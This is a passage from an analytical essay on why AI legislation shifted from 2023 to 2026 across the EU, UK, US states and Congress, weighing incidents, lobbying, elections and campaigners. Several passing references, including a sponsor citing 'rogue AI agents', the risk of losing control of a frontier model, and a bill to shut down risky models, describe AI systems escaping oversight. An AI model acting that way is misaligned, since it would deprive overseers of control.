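A week before that deadline, an amendment took effect that postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, when its main concern was that complicated rules were holding European companies back. The delay shows that lawmakers can loosen AI rules during an alarming summer. But the postponed duties deal more with nearer harms, such as discrimination, than with the risk of losing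 control of a frontier model.

In July 2024, Britain's new Labour government said it would seek to put requirements on companies developing the most powerful AI models, but the planned bill stalled and hasn't passed. The lawmakers who signed ControlAI's text have not revived it, because ministers control most of Parliament's time.

### What caused the changes

From 2023 to 2026, the federal government required AI safety reports, scrapped that requirement, moved against state laws and then began to vet models itself. General concern about AI barely changed in Pew's surveys over the same years, so it can't explain these reversals.

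The change of president is the obvious explanation for what happened in 2025, but it doesn't explain why the same president went from fighting state regulation in December 2025 to asking for tests in June 2026. Bullock dates this shift to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. There is good evidence that Mythos was the main cause, since officials gave those abilities as their reason and chose controls aimed at cybersecurity. Public opinion had turned against data centres shortly before, but controls on who can use a model don't address concerns about electricity bills.

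The Hugging Face break-in probably affected the timing of bills more than their content. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, and two days later the FRONTIER Act and a bill to let the government shut down risky models appeared. The FRONTIER Act's main provisions were already in its June draft. Baeza Garcia links the shutdown bill directly to the incident, but it is not known whether that bill also had an earlier draft.

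Senate negotiations on an AI safety bill must have begun before Jacob Coxon resigned. On 10 September, two days after his resignation, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Negotiators could hardly have reached that stage in two days. Coxon's warning may have hurried them, but by December their bill was not among the three that Hashim and colleagues considered serious.

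Sponsors' explanations are useful but not conclusive evidence of why they acted. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote that he had been hearing about an existential threat for years. He introduced the MONITOR Act only after the events of 2026, so hearing the argument was clearly not enough. He cited rogue AI agents and the speed of progress. Don Beyer, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, similarly cited recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Both men may be right about their motives, but lawmakers also look better citing incidents and experts than citing polls or an election.

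The election's influence is harder to judge. Beyer and his colleagues published their outline 16 days after the vote. They had probably been working on such a detailed plan for longer, but they may have waited to see the results. Fear of losing a seat is a weak explanation, since few voters chose their member of Congress based on AI. Still, the defeats of industry-backed candidates may have made other politicians less afraid of the industry's money.

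The effect of lobbying is easier to see in the bills that fail than in the ones lawmakers introduce. Leading the Future began in August 2025, the month after the Senate's 99 to 1 vote, and federal action against state laws followed in December. The timing is consistent with the group having influenced that action, but Trump's advisers had wanted to block state laws anyway. Lobbying, disagreement over details or a crowded calendar can keep a bill from reaching the floor, and any of these could have stalled the 11 bills stuck in the House.

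AI companies also try to shape the bills they publicly welcome. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that passing it could forestall stronger rules later. The SAFE AI and MONITOR proposals that followed were stronger than the draft, so it did not lower every lawmaker's ambitions.

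On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups campaigning for regulation wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and no override of strong state laws (ARI, 2026). The SAFE AI Act largely matches these demands, but the revised FRONTIER Act lacks the binding standards. The letter may have influenced the SAFE AI Act, or the bill's sponsors may already have agreed with the groups. Comparing drafts from before and after the letter would help show which.

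### Did bold bills make milder ones easier?

California offers the strongest evidence that failed bills helped later ones pass. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but he then asked a group of experts for advice on frontier AI, and their report recommended transparency and incident reporting. State Senator Scott Wiener used the report to reshape SB 53, which became law in 2025. SB 1047 had made Newsom responsible for finding an alternative and given supporters and opponents a year to work out what they could accept.

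Newsom and Hochul both negotiated with legislators who had already passed a stronger bill, so they had something to bargain over. This differs from the idea that an extreme proposal makes a moderate one look reasonable, because a bill with no chance of passing doesn't create that pressure. The bold state bills may also have had a downside, since the prospect of strict and differing state laws gave the industry a reason to seek a federal override.

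The Sanders and Casar bill has had less visible effect. The July version of the FRONTIER Act came before it, and none of the three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act mentioned a ban when they released their outline. Radical demands also didn't increase support for moderates in the earlier experiments on activist groups. So far the bill has mainly shown where its sponsors stand and given other supporters of a ban a specific proposal to endorse.

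Pacing is a more plausible example of an idea moving from campaigners into legislation. The SAFE AI Act was the first of the federal bills to address pacing directly, and it came about four months after the AI employees' letter. The letter's request was easier for a bipartisan group to adopt because it was mild and some companies backed it.

Trump's own controls may have helped the MONITOR Act more than Sanders did. Hashim and colleagues observe that the Act's licensing system would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. Republicans would find it hard to call government approval unthinkable after a Republican president had used it, though they could still object to making it permanent. If this precedent does weaken their opposition, at least some Republicans are likely to sponsor a licensing bill in the new Congress.
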